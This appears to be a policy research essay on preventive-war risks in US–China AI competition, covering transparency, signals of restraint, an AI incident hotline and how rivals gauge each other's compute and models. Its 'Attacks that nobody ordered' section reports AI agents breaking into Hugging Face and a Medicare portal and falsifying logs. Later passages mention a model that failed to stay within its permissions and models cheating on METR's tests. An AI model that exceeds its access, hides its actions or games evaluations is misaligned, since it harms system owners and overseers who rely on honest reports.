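Openness therefore prevents attacks when governments are already afraid but causes them when governments are relaxed. A secretive state is also safe only as long as harmless states are secretive too, so it can lose its protection even if only some rivals open up. Suppose that 10 of the 100 rivals are near a breakthrough, and that 70 of the 90 harmless ones reveal their progress. That leaves 30 silent rivals, including the 10 near a breakthrough. The government now sees a one-in-three chance that each silent rival is dangerous, and attacks all 30, 20 of which are harmless.

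Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he then pushed the American programme forward, and it launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but other countries didn't know how advanced the South African programme was.

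But uncertainty doesn't protect a state whose rival overestimates it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States built many more in response. By 1961 the United States had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik and the missile build-up led to races rather than attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about the trap.

A state can keep some of the protection by not boasting. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI, and whose rival feels insecure, not to oversell what AGI could do in war. He admits that the American government has limited influence over this, because companies have strong reasons to make dramatic claims to investors. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial motives to keep major breakthroughs fairly public, so a lead may also be hard to hide for long. If they are right, a government that relies on its rival's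 ignorance may only postpone the shock, and the rival may be angrier for having been deceived.

### What states could reveal more safely

Different kinds of information carry different risks. The table gives a rough judgement of what a rival could gain from each.

| What a state reveals | Help with copying | Help with finding targets | Evidence of who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites of its largest data centres** | None | Little that satellites miss | Some |
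| **A pass in a test of compliance** | None | None | Only that it is within the limit |
| **Methods for keeping AI under control** | Those methods | None | A little |
| **Research up to an agreed past date** | A lot | Little | Less as the research ages |
| **Its latest test scores** | Little | None | A lot |
| **The layout and defences of its data centres** | Little | A lot | Little |
| **Its best models and algorithms** | A lot | Some, through their flaws | A lot |

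The transparency–security trade-off largely doesn't apply to the sites of huge data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can already watch them being built, so confirming where they are reveals little. Passing a compliance test is better still, because the result doesn't show which state is ahead, but it reassures a rival only if the limit is well below anything dangerous. Refusing or failing the test would also reveal a good deal, and might frighten the rival into attacking.

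Delay reduces some of the risk of sharing research. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over everything it discovered before a certain date, which would help the laggard without exposing the leader's newest work. The delay would have to be long enough to protect the lead but short enough for the research to be worth having. If AI advanced quickly, there might be no delay that met both conditions.

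Methods for controlling AI are promising for a different reason. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cut corners on safety because it slows them down. If a shared method made AI safer without slowing development much, even close rivals would have less reason to take risks. The method would do less to prevent an attack, since a state that fears domination would not be reassured to learn that its rival had firm control of its AI. A government might also hesitate to share a method that made AI follow orders more reliably, because a more obedient AI could be a better weapon.

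## Reducing the fear without inspection

A state can make a rival less likely to attack without revealing anything new. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, considers three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. The state can protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure the rival that it has little to fear.

An earlier example shows how each might work. A government saw a 50% chance that a rival would abuse a 20-year lead in AI, and a 40% chance that an attack would end the rival's project. On average, attacking would prevent 40 units of harm, and the government would lose 30. If the rival spread its work across hardened sites and cut the attack's chance of success to 25%, an attack would prevent only 25 units. If the rival threatened retaliation, the government's expected loss might rise to 45. If the rival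 persuaded the government that the chance of abuse was only 30%, an attack would prevent 24 units.

Any one of these changes would stop the attack, but protection and threats leave the government just as frightened of the rival's AI, so it would still have reason to race and to look for an easier kind of attack. Reassurance reduces the fear itself, but it is the hardest to achieve because even a government that planned to dominate its rivals would promise not to.

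### Making a promise costly

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) explores how the United States could make such a promise believable. It defines "trampling" as an attempt to destroy another country's independence with the help of AI, and restraint as deciding not to trample anyone, even with AI that would make it easy. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, since a preventive war with a power like China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

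A promise is more believable if it costs something. Patell and Guest use a classification of such costs by the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes | A public vow that would shame a president who broke it |
| **Sunk** | Now | No | Paying for research on AI that refuses to help with conquest |
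| **Instalment** | Later | No | Continuing to pay for that research every year |
| **Reducible** | Now | Yes | Handing over assets that the state forfeits if it attacks |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose that the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because peace would also give it time to finish its AI and dominate everyone. China would therefore learn nothing from seeing the United States make such a sacrifice.

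Costs that depend on what the United States does later are more useful. If an aggressive government would lose 120 by dominating a rival, it would do better to keep its word. But it probably wouldn't lose that much from damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and other states could do little to punish a country that had just come to dominate them.

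Patell and Guest see more potential in material costs, such as an escrow, in which a third party holds assets as a guarantee. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival, which would make the attack harder. Patell and Guest call this idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like it today.

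### Promises that have to survive a shift in power

AI could weaken all these signals by changing how much their costs matter. A forfeit of 120 outweighs a gain of 100, but it would hardly matter if powerful AI made domination worth 1,000. This is the commitment problem again, because a country's promise has to bind it after it has become much stronger. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the amount in escrow as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

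Intentions also change. China might be certain that the current American president is restrained and still worry about the next one. If each four-year term brought a 10% chance of an aggressive government, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 41%. Leaders may also become more aggressive once domination is possible. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because each meeting gives a rival new evidence about the people now in charge. A large escrow would help more, because it would give whoever was in office a reason to keep the promise.

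The most ambitious answer is a foreclosure guarantee, Patell and Guest's term for an action that leaves a state unable to trample its rivals. American companies might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to do so or refuses to use them. They could encourage refusal, for instance, by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Engineers might also design weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If China were sure such a guarantee worked, it would not need to know what any American president wanted.

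But nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. An AI that refused to plan a conquest might still help build a successor that would agree, or make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons. China would also have to check that the guarantee was real and that the United States had no other advanced AI hidden somewhere. A guarantee strong enough to remove the fear completely would therefore still require some inspection.

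More modest steps are possible now. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of caution about using force, and giving Congress more say over it. American law generally requires the president to tell the intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but lets the president tell only a small group of congressional leaders, or sometimes delay telling anyone in Congress. Closing these gaps would make a secret first strike politically riskier. Announcing a new rule about AI-designed weapons could backfire, though, because it might suggest that the United States expected to have some soon.

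### How doubt can make reassurance easier

Patell and Guest think restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Americans would use it to trample others.

Suppose Chinese leaders put the first chance at 50%, the second at 50% if the first is true, and the third at 40% if both are. They would then estimate a 10% chance of being trampled. If they would attack at anything above 8%, American restraint that halved the third figure would lower their estimate to 5% and prevent the attack. But if they were certain of the first two, the same restraint would only lower their estimate from 40% to 20%, and they would still attack.

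Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any American advantage to be temporary. Restraint would then need to last only until the rival caught up or found some other way to protect itself.

This complicates the idea that hidden AI invites attack. Leaders who can't tell whether an American breakthrough is close need less reassurance about American intentions than leaders who can see that it is. But the benefit is limited, because the same doubts already make an attack less likely. In the example, halving the third figure changes the decision only if the initial estimate is between 8% and 16%. Below that range, China would not have attacked anyway, and above it the reassurance is too weak to prevent an attack. The doubts would also help little if China tended to assume the worst.

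A promise from the American government would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the AI of Google-owned DeepMind as part of American state power. A company's boasts could therefore weaken a president's reassurance.

### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, relies less on persuading anyone. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, not to win the race or slow it down. The strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

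Restraint is meant to change what China believes about American intentions, whereas Rideout mainly reduces how much the United States has to fear. In the example of two peaceful states, a secure peace was worth 10 and living under a rival with a decisive advantage was worth 1. A state that saw a 30% chance of its rival gaining that advantage could tolerate a 30% risk of attack without striking first. If better defences raised the value of living under such a rival from 1 to 5, the state could tolerate a risk of about 45%. It would strike regardless of what its rival did only if the chance of the rival gaining the advantage passed 80%, instead of 44%.

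A resilient state can therefore risk waiting even if its rival's promises are worthless. Its resilience does less to reassure the rival, which may feel no safer unless it builds its own defences. The rival may even feel less safe, because a system that could defeat Chinese AI-enabled weapons after a Chinese attack could also protect the United States from retaliation after an American one. Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence would then apply to the measures meant to reduce the danger.

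Combining the two approaches would make up for some of these weaknesses. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM does this by adding resilience to mutual promises not to attack. He accepts that there is too little trust for the promises to be enough alone, but thinks other confidence-building measures could build on them.

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one country could seize total control. If he is right, a sudden bid for domination is less likely than a series of emergencies, including some in which AI causes unintended harm. In early 2026 he thought the first of these might be only months away.

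### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other complies, but the agreement addresses the fear that a machine might start a nuclear war before any leader could stop it.

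After talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

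On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical. The Americans said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese said it would take place in November.

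The most obvious difference between the two governments' accounts of the conversation was a minor one, over its name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's account.

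The statements did not say what counted as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or an intrusion that used AI would count, and who would answer the calls. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that officials mostly relied on direct contact between senior figures.

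Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action, and that AI should not be able to launch one by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

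The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding Bessent described. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human could approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds, without time to judge it, and both governments could still claim to have kept the agreement.

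The two presidents also met Russia's Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, all three repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the AI dialogue, planned to hold its next session on 27 November.

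### Attacks that nobody ordered

Several incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, showed why governments might want such a channel. In June, an agent built by the American company OpenAI got into a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. Nearly 700 agents using OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

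Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to think that the United States had attacked it. A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its health records might conclude that it had been attacked. Investigators would normally associate skilled intrusion, coordination and false records with a foreign intelligence service. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington could convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

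Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a government system and think there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. If Washington denied it over a hotline, they would learn very little, because a guilty government would probably deny it too. If innocent governments always deny such things and guilty ones do so 90% of the time, the officials' estimate would fall only to 28%.

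Evidence would be more persuasive. Suppose that an innocent government has an 80% chance of stopping the agent and handing over its records within a day, while a guilty government has a 20% chance. If the records arrive, the estimated chance of guilt falls to about 10%. If they don't, it rises to 63%. A hotline could therefore make an innocent government look guilty if that government had nothing useful to send.

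False logs like those in the Hugging Face case could easily keep even an honest government from knowing what its companies' agents had done. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials might at first have sincerely denied that an American system was involved. They would then have had to admit they were wrong, and China might have doubted their next denial.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would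 keep the number of notices manageable, but it might leave out a quiet intrusion into a government database, which would look like spying.

Reporting an incident early also has drawbacks. The government would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of an AI, and might reveal which defences the AI had beaten. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government might be tempted to wait until it was sure the other side had noticed, and by then much of the benefit of reporting would be gone.

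### Fear of what a rival will become

A channel that worked well could still prevent a war. Suppose China sees a 30% chance of an American breakthrough, so it can tolerate a 30% risk of attack without striking first. During a crisis over Taiwan, an unexplained intrusion raises its estimate of that risk from 20% to 40%, and China prepares to strike. If a prompt explanation lowers the estimate to 25%, China holds back.

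But the explanation would not change the 30% chance of a breakthrough. If China had put that chance at 40%, it could have tolerated only a 12% risk of attack, and it would have struck with or without the call. A hotline can weaken the pre-emptive motive, but explaining a past event can do little to weaken the preventive one.

An incident report might even increase that fear. If the United States had to tell China that hundreds of American AI agents had organised a break-in and covered their tracks, China would learn that the intrusion was an accident, but also how capable the agents were. Chinese officials who had thought of American AI as a commercial product might start to see it as a weapon.

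The dialogue could reduce the fear a little more than the hotline. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which they could do without revealing their own results. If both used similar tests, they would be less likely to look at the same model and disagree about whether a decisive advantage was two years away or twenty. This would reduce only the fear that comes from misjudging AI, and it would take time. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the most realistic goal for now was to start talking about how each country sees the risks.

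Baliga and Sjöström's model suggests that even simple talks can calm two governments that would both rather avoid a fight. But the arrangements so far are nearly costless, in Patell and Guest's terms. A government that ignored the incident channel would lose some goodwill, and one that broke an unwritten understanding about human control could deny ever agreeing to it. Neither arrangement limits what the two countries may build or how they may use a decisive lead.

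The United States has also made clear that it wants to keep its lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. He sees no conflict between this competition and an agreement to keep humans in charge of military action, and he may be right. But the United States has given no reassurance to Chinese leaders who worry about how advanced American AI will be in 2030.

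## How much a rival can see of another state's AI

A hotline does little to change what a government fears about a rival's future AI, so what the government can find out for itself matters a lot. Outsiders can see a country's largest data centres and the models its companies release, but much less of its training runs, new algorithms, unreleased models and military use of AI.

### Chips and data centres

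The best public evidence about data centres comes from Epoch AI, which began tracking 13 American sites in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and now lists 99 in several countries. Its *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That is far above the 15% of frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported as matched to buildings. The added sites may explain part of the gap, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

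Analysts first look for sites in news reports, building permits and satellite images. An AI data centre usually has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation, which together distinguish it from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how much power the computers use. They divide that by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers with two fans each provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But when its analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

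The method also works in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, which analysts inferred partly from the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers but gave off no visible vapour and still had a crane over it, so analysts judged it not yet fully working. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. In August three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment and computing power equal to roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone watching the site had 20 months' notice of the first building and longer for the others.

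The images show how much electricity a site can use, but not which chips are inside. Epoch infers from other evidence that Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, gets about two and a half times as much computing power from each megawatt. With chips as efficient as those, Horinger would have the computing power of about 200,000 H100s and could look the same from above.

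Some sites are also easy to miss. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's compute.

Estimates of chip supply help a rival put an upper limit on how much a country could be hiding. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei, and that it will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, so these figures are rough. They also leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have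 smuggled in or rent abroad. But even if the figures were off by a factor of two or three, Huawei would still trail Nvidia.

### What a data centre is computing

It is much harder to tell what a known data centre is doing. Vapour above a cooling tower shows that the computers are on, but they could be answering customers' questions or training the next model. Epoch often does not know which company uses a site, because AI developers keep many of their rental deals secret.

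A developer may also need surprisingly few chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish the training in 90 days, assuming as before that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | H100s needed |
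|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | 6,800 |
| **Grok 4** (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 160,000 |
| **GPT-5** (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 21,000 |
| **Kimi K2.5** (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 1,900 |

Epoch calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even so, Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of GPT-5's compute, and easily beat GPT-4 with just over a quarter of GPT-4's. Better algorithms and data probably explain much of the difference, and developers can save effort by training on the output of other companies' models. This supports Arnold's argument that hardware is a poor guide to progress.

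The 1,900 chips needed to train Kimi K2.5 would use only about two megawatts, well below the ten megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, the Horinger site could train Kimi K2.5 in about two days or GPT-5 in less than a month. An analyst who knew every detail of the site's construction could infer very little from them about which model Huawei was training.

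Less information about AI models has been made public as the models have become more capable. Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train an open model because its developer usually publishes its size and the amount of data it was trained on. Companies rarely publish either figure for closed models, which customers can use but not download. Epoch's table has no compute estimates for closed models of 2026 such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for some open Chinese models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6.

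Outsiders also cannot always trust what companies say about how they trained their models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other evidence to examine several such claims. One is from the Chinese company Meituan, which says it used 50,000 Chinese-made chips to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If that is true, American export controls restrict China less than they seem to. Outsiders could download such a model and still not know which chips were used to train it.

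New algorithms are the hardest part of a state's AI for a rival to see. A company can keep a better training method secret until it publishes the method, someone leaks it or a rival discovers it independently. Its effect may show up in the next model, but by then the company has had the method for months.

### Released models

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it. Epoch estimated in May that, since January 2026, the best open models have reached a given index score about four months after the best closed ones. The score gap averaged eight points. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 in November 2025.

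The gap between open and closed models is only a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. Many people treat the two as the same because most of the leading open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American. But some Chinese companies also have closed models, and neither country's laboratories release everything they have.

Governments also test foreign models themselves. The Trump administration's AI plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, to publish evaluations of China's best models. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include assessing what adversaries' AI can do. In November 2025, CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American models. In April 2026, it put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight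 months behind the frontier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro's hacking skills and reached a different figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it on these tasks. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on this test than a model released seven months before it, and that older model was not among the best at hacking in its time.

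Official testers have put the same model five months, more than seven months and about eight months behind, even though anyone can download it. These estimates don't contradict each other, because the testers measured different things. But a government that wants to know whether a rival is "close" has to decide which skills count.

UK AISI and Epoch AI also disagree about the trend. UK AISI found that the best open model of June 2026, China's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models tested through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open models may be catching up faster in hacking than in general. Each estimate could also depend heavily on the timing of a single release, because there are so few models to compare.

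Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It concluded that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put Epoch's estimate of four months closer to eight. However, private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look too large.

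Even with these errors, a government can learn a lot about a released model in a few weeks. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking skills. They called their findings preliminary in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found it well behind the leading American models at attacking software but ahead of GLM-5.2. These results would have given an American official worried specifically about Kimi K3 some reassurance.

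### The DeepSeek surprise

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, according to The Cipher Brief. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025. It reasoned step by step before answering, much like OpenAI's best models, and its low reported cost alarmed investors in American technology companies. The Cipher Brief, quoted in AI Frontiers, inferred that the intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research to provide a warning".

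That inference may be right, but officials can also be surprised because they didn't read their agencies' warnings or didn't take them seriously. Without the classified assessments from late 2024, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies missed R1 or warned of it.

Much of the relevant information was already public. In November 2024 DeepSeek had shown R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, and said it rivalled OpenAI's first reasoning model on mathematics tests. In December the company released DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that gave V3's size, training data, chips and the cost of its final training run. An analyst who had read both announcements in December could reasonably have expected something like R1 soon.

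DeepSeek's cost claim for V3 caused more confusion than the model itself. The company reported that the final training run used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the figure as the cost of the whole project.

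The claim is believable if taken literally. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters active at any one time, times the amount of training data. For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a normal speed for such hardware. Epoch estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations for an updated R1 and labels the estimate "Confident". In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* paper that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

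But the sum is a poor guide to the cost of building a company that can do this. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. By that estimate, a few million dollars is nearly a hundred times too low for a leading AI laboratory, even counting only chips.

R1 also mattered less in practice than the alarm suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike later Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. That is probably too strong, since a great many people downloaded R1, but it fits the test results. Even the improved version of May 2025 scored 142 on Epoch's index, five points below OpenAI's o3, which had come out the month before.

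The episode therefore involved both of the errors Arnold worries about. American officials apparently missed a Chinese advance that DeepSeek had partly announced, and some observers then exaggerated it. The main problem was that too few people had read or understood what DeepSeek published, so more openness would have done little to prevent either mistake. A future breakthrough, however, might come with no technical report.

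### Models that stay inside the company

A company usually has a model for some time before the public does. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In August 2026 the company warned that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it began giving customers access on 3 September. Outsiders knew that both models existed, but they might not know about a model that its developer used only for its own research.

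Several AI models stayed unreleased in 2026. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, announced in May, as unreleased and gives it no index score. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model. A foreign mathematician could study the proofs and conclude that the model was very good at mathematics, but could not tell from them whether it was equally good at breaking into computers or how much computing power it needed.

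Suppose tests show a Chinese laboratory four months behind the best American model on sale, and the American company has a private model three months ahead of that one. The real gap is seven months if the tests are accurate. If they underestimate the gap between released models by four months, the Chinese laboratory is 11 months behind while believing it is only four behind.

A rival might notice that a company had stopped releasing better models without knowing whether it had found a safety problem, run short of computing power, or decided to keep a powerful system for itself. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons could look just like hiding it to a Chinese official who already suspected the worst. American companies that become more careful about releasing models may therefore make foreign governments more nervous, unless the companies explain the delay in a way that outsiders can check.

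### How well developers understand their own models

Spies who got hold of a company's internal results might still not know what its model can do, because developers and professional testers often can't measure it. One reason is Pruet and colleagues' point about extra reasoning time. Two results from 2026 suggest how large the errors can be.

The first is the "time horizon", from the American testing organisation METR. This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Cheating means passing by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons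 above 16 hours reliably.

If time horizons double every four months, a rate close to several recent estimates, the gap between 11 hours and 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress, so two governments could disagree widely. It is unclear which figure should worry a rival more. Cheating may inflate a model's score above its ability at honest work, but finding flaws in a computer system is a useful skill for an attacker.

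The second result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. The foundation uses the lower score to compare companies, but the higher one may be a better guide to the performance OpenAI can get from its model.

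A country that stole Astra without the tools around it might test the model, get a score of about 62.7%, and wrongly conclude that it knew how capable the American system was. CAISI and AISI could make the same mistake with Chinese models. AISI says its tests probably understate slightly what open models can do, because it did not spend time tuning the models for each task.

Because of these errors, a company probably could not prove to a rival that its AI was harmless by sharing test scores alone. Its AI could also come close to a dangerous capability without the company noticing, in which case spying on the company's managers would not give another government a clear warning.

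### Military use

Armed forces reveal some of their plans through budgets, speeches and contracts. The Chinese procurement requests mentioned earlier show demand for military AI, but not whether the resulting systems work. A drone running ordinary software may look the same as one with much better AI, and its owner can change the software overnight.

Even a government with excellent sources inside a rival's laboratories, who could tell it how good the rival's AI models were, could badly misjudge the rival's army. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. However good the feast, he said, "If your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Another interviewee thought that officials had enough information about AI but did not really believe it.

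Exercises and wars eventually reveal some of this, as they do with other weapons, but by then it is too late for a state to learn that it has prepared for the wrong thing. This layer is probably the most opaque, though it also changes the most slowly, since training and production take time.

### What Washington and Beijing can see of each other

The United States can study China's released models more closely than China can study America's. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so American officials can download, change and test them for as long as they like. Chinese officials can at most use the leading American models remotely, unless they steal a copy. Stealing from an American laboratory may be easier than stealing from a Chinese one, given what Arnold wrote about lax security in the West.

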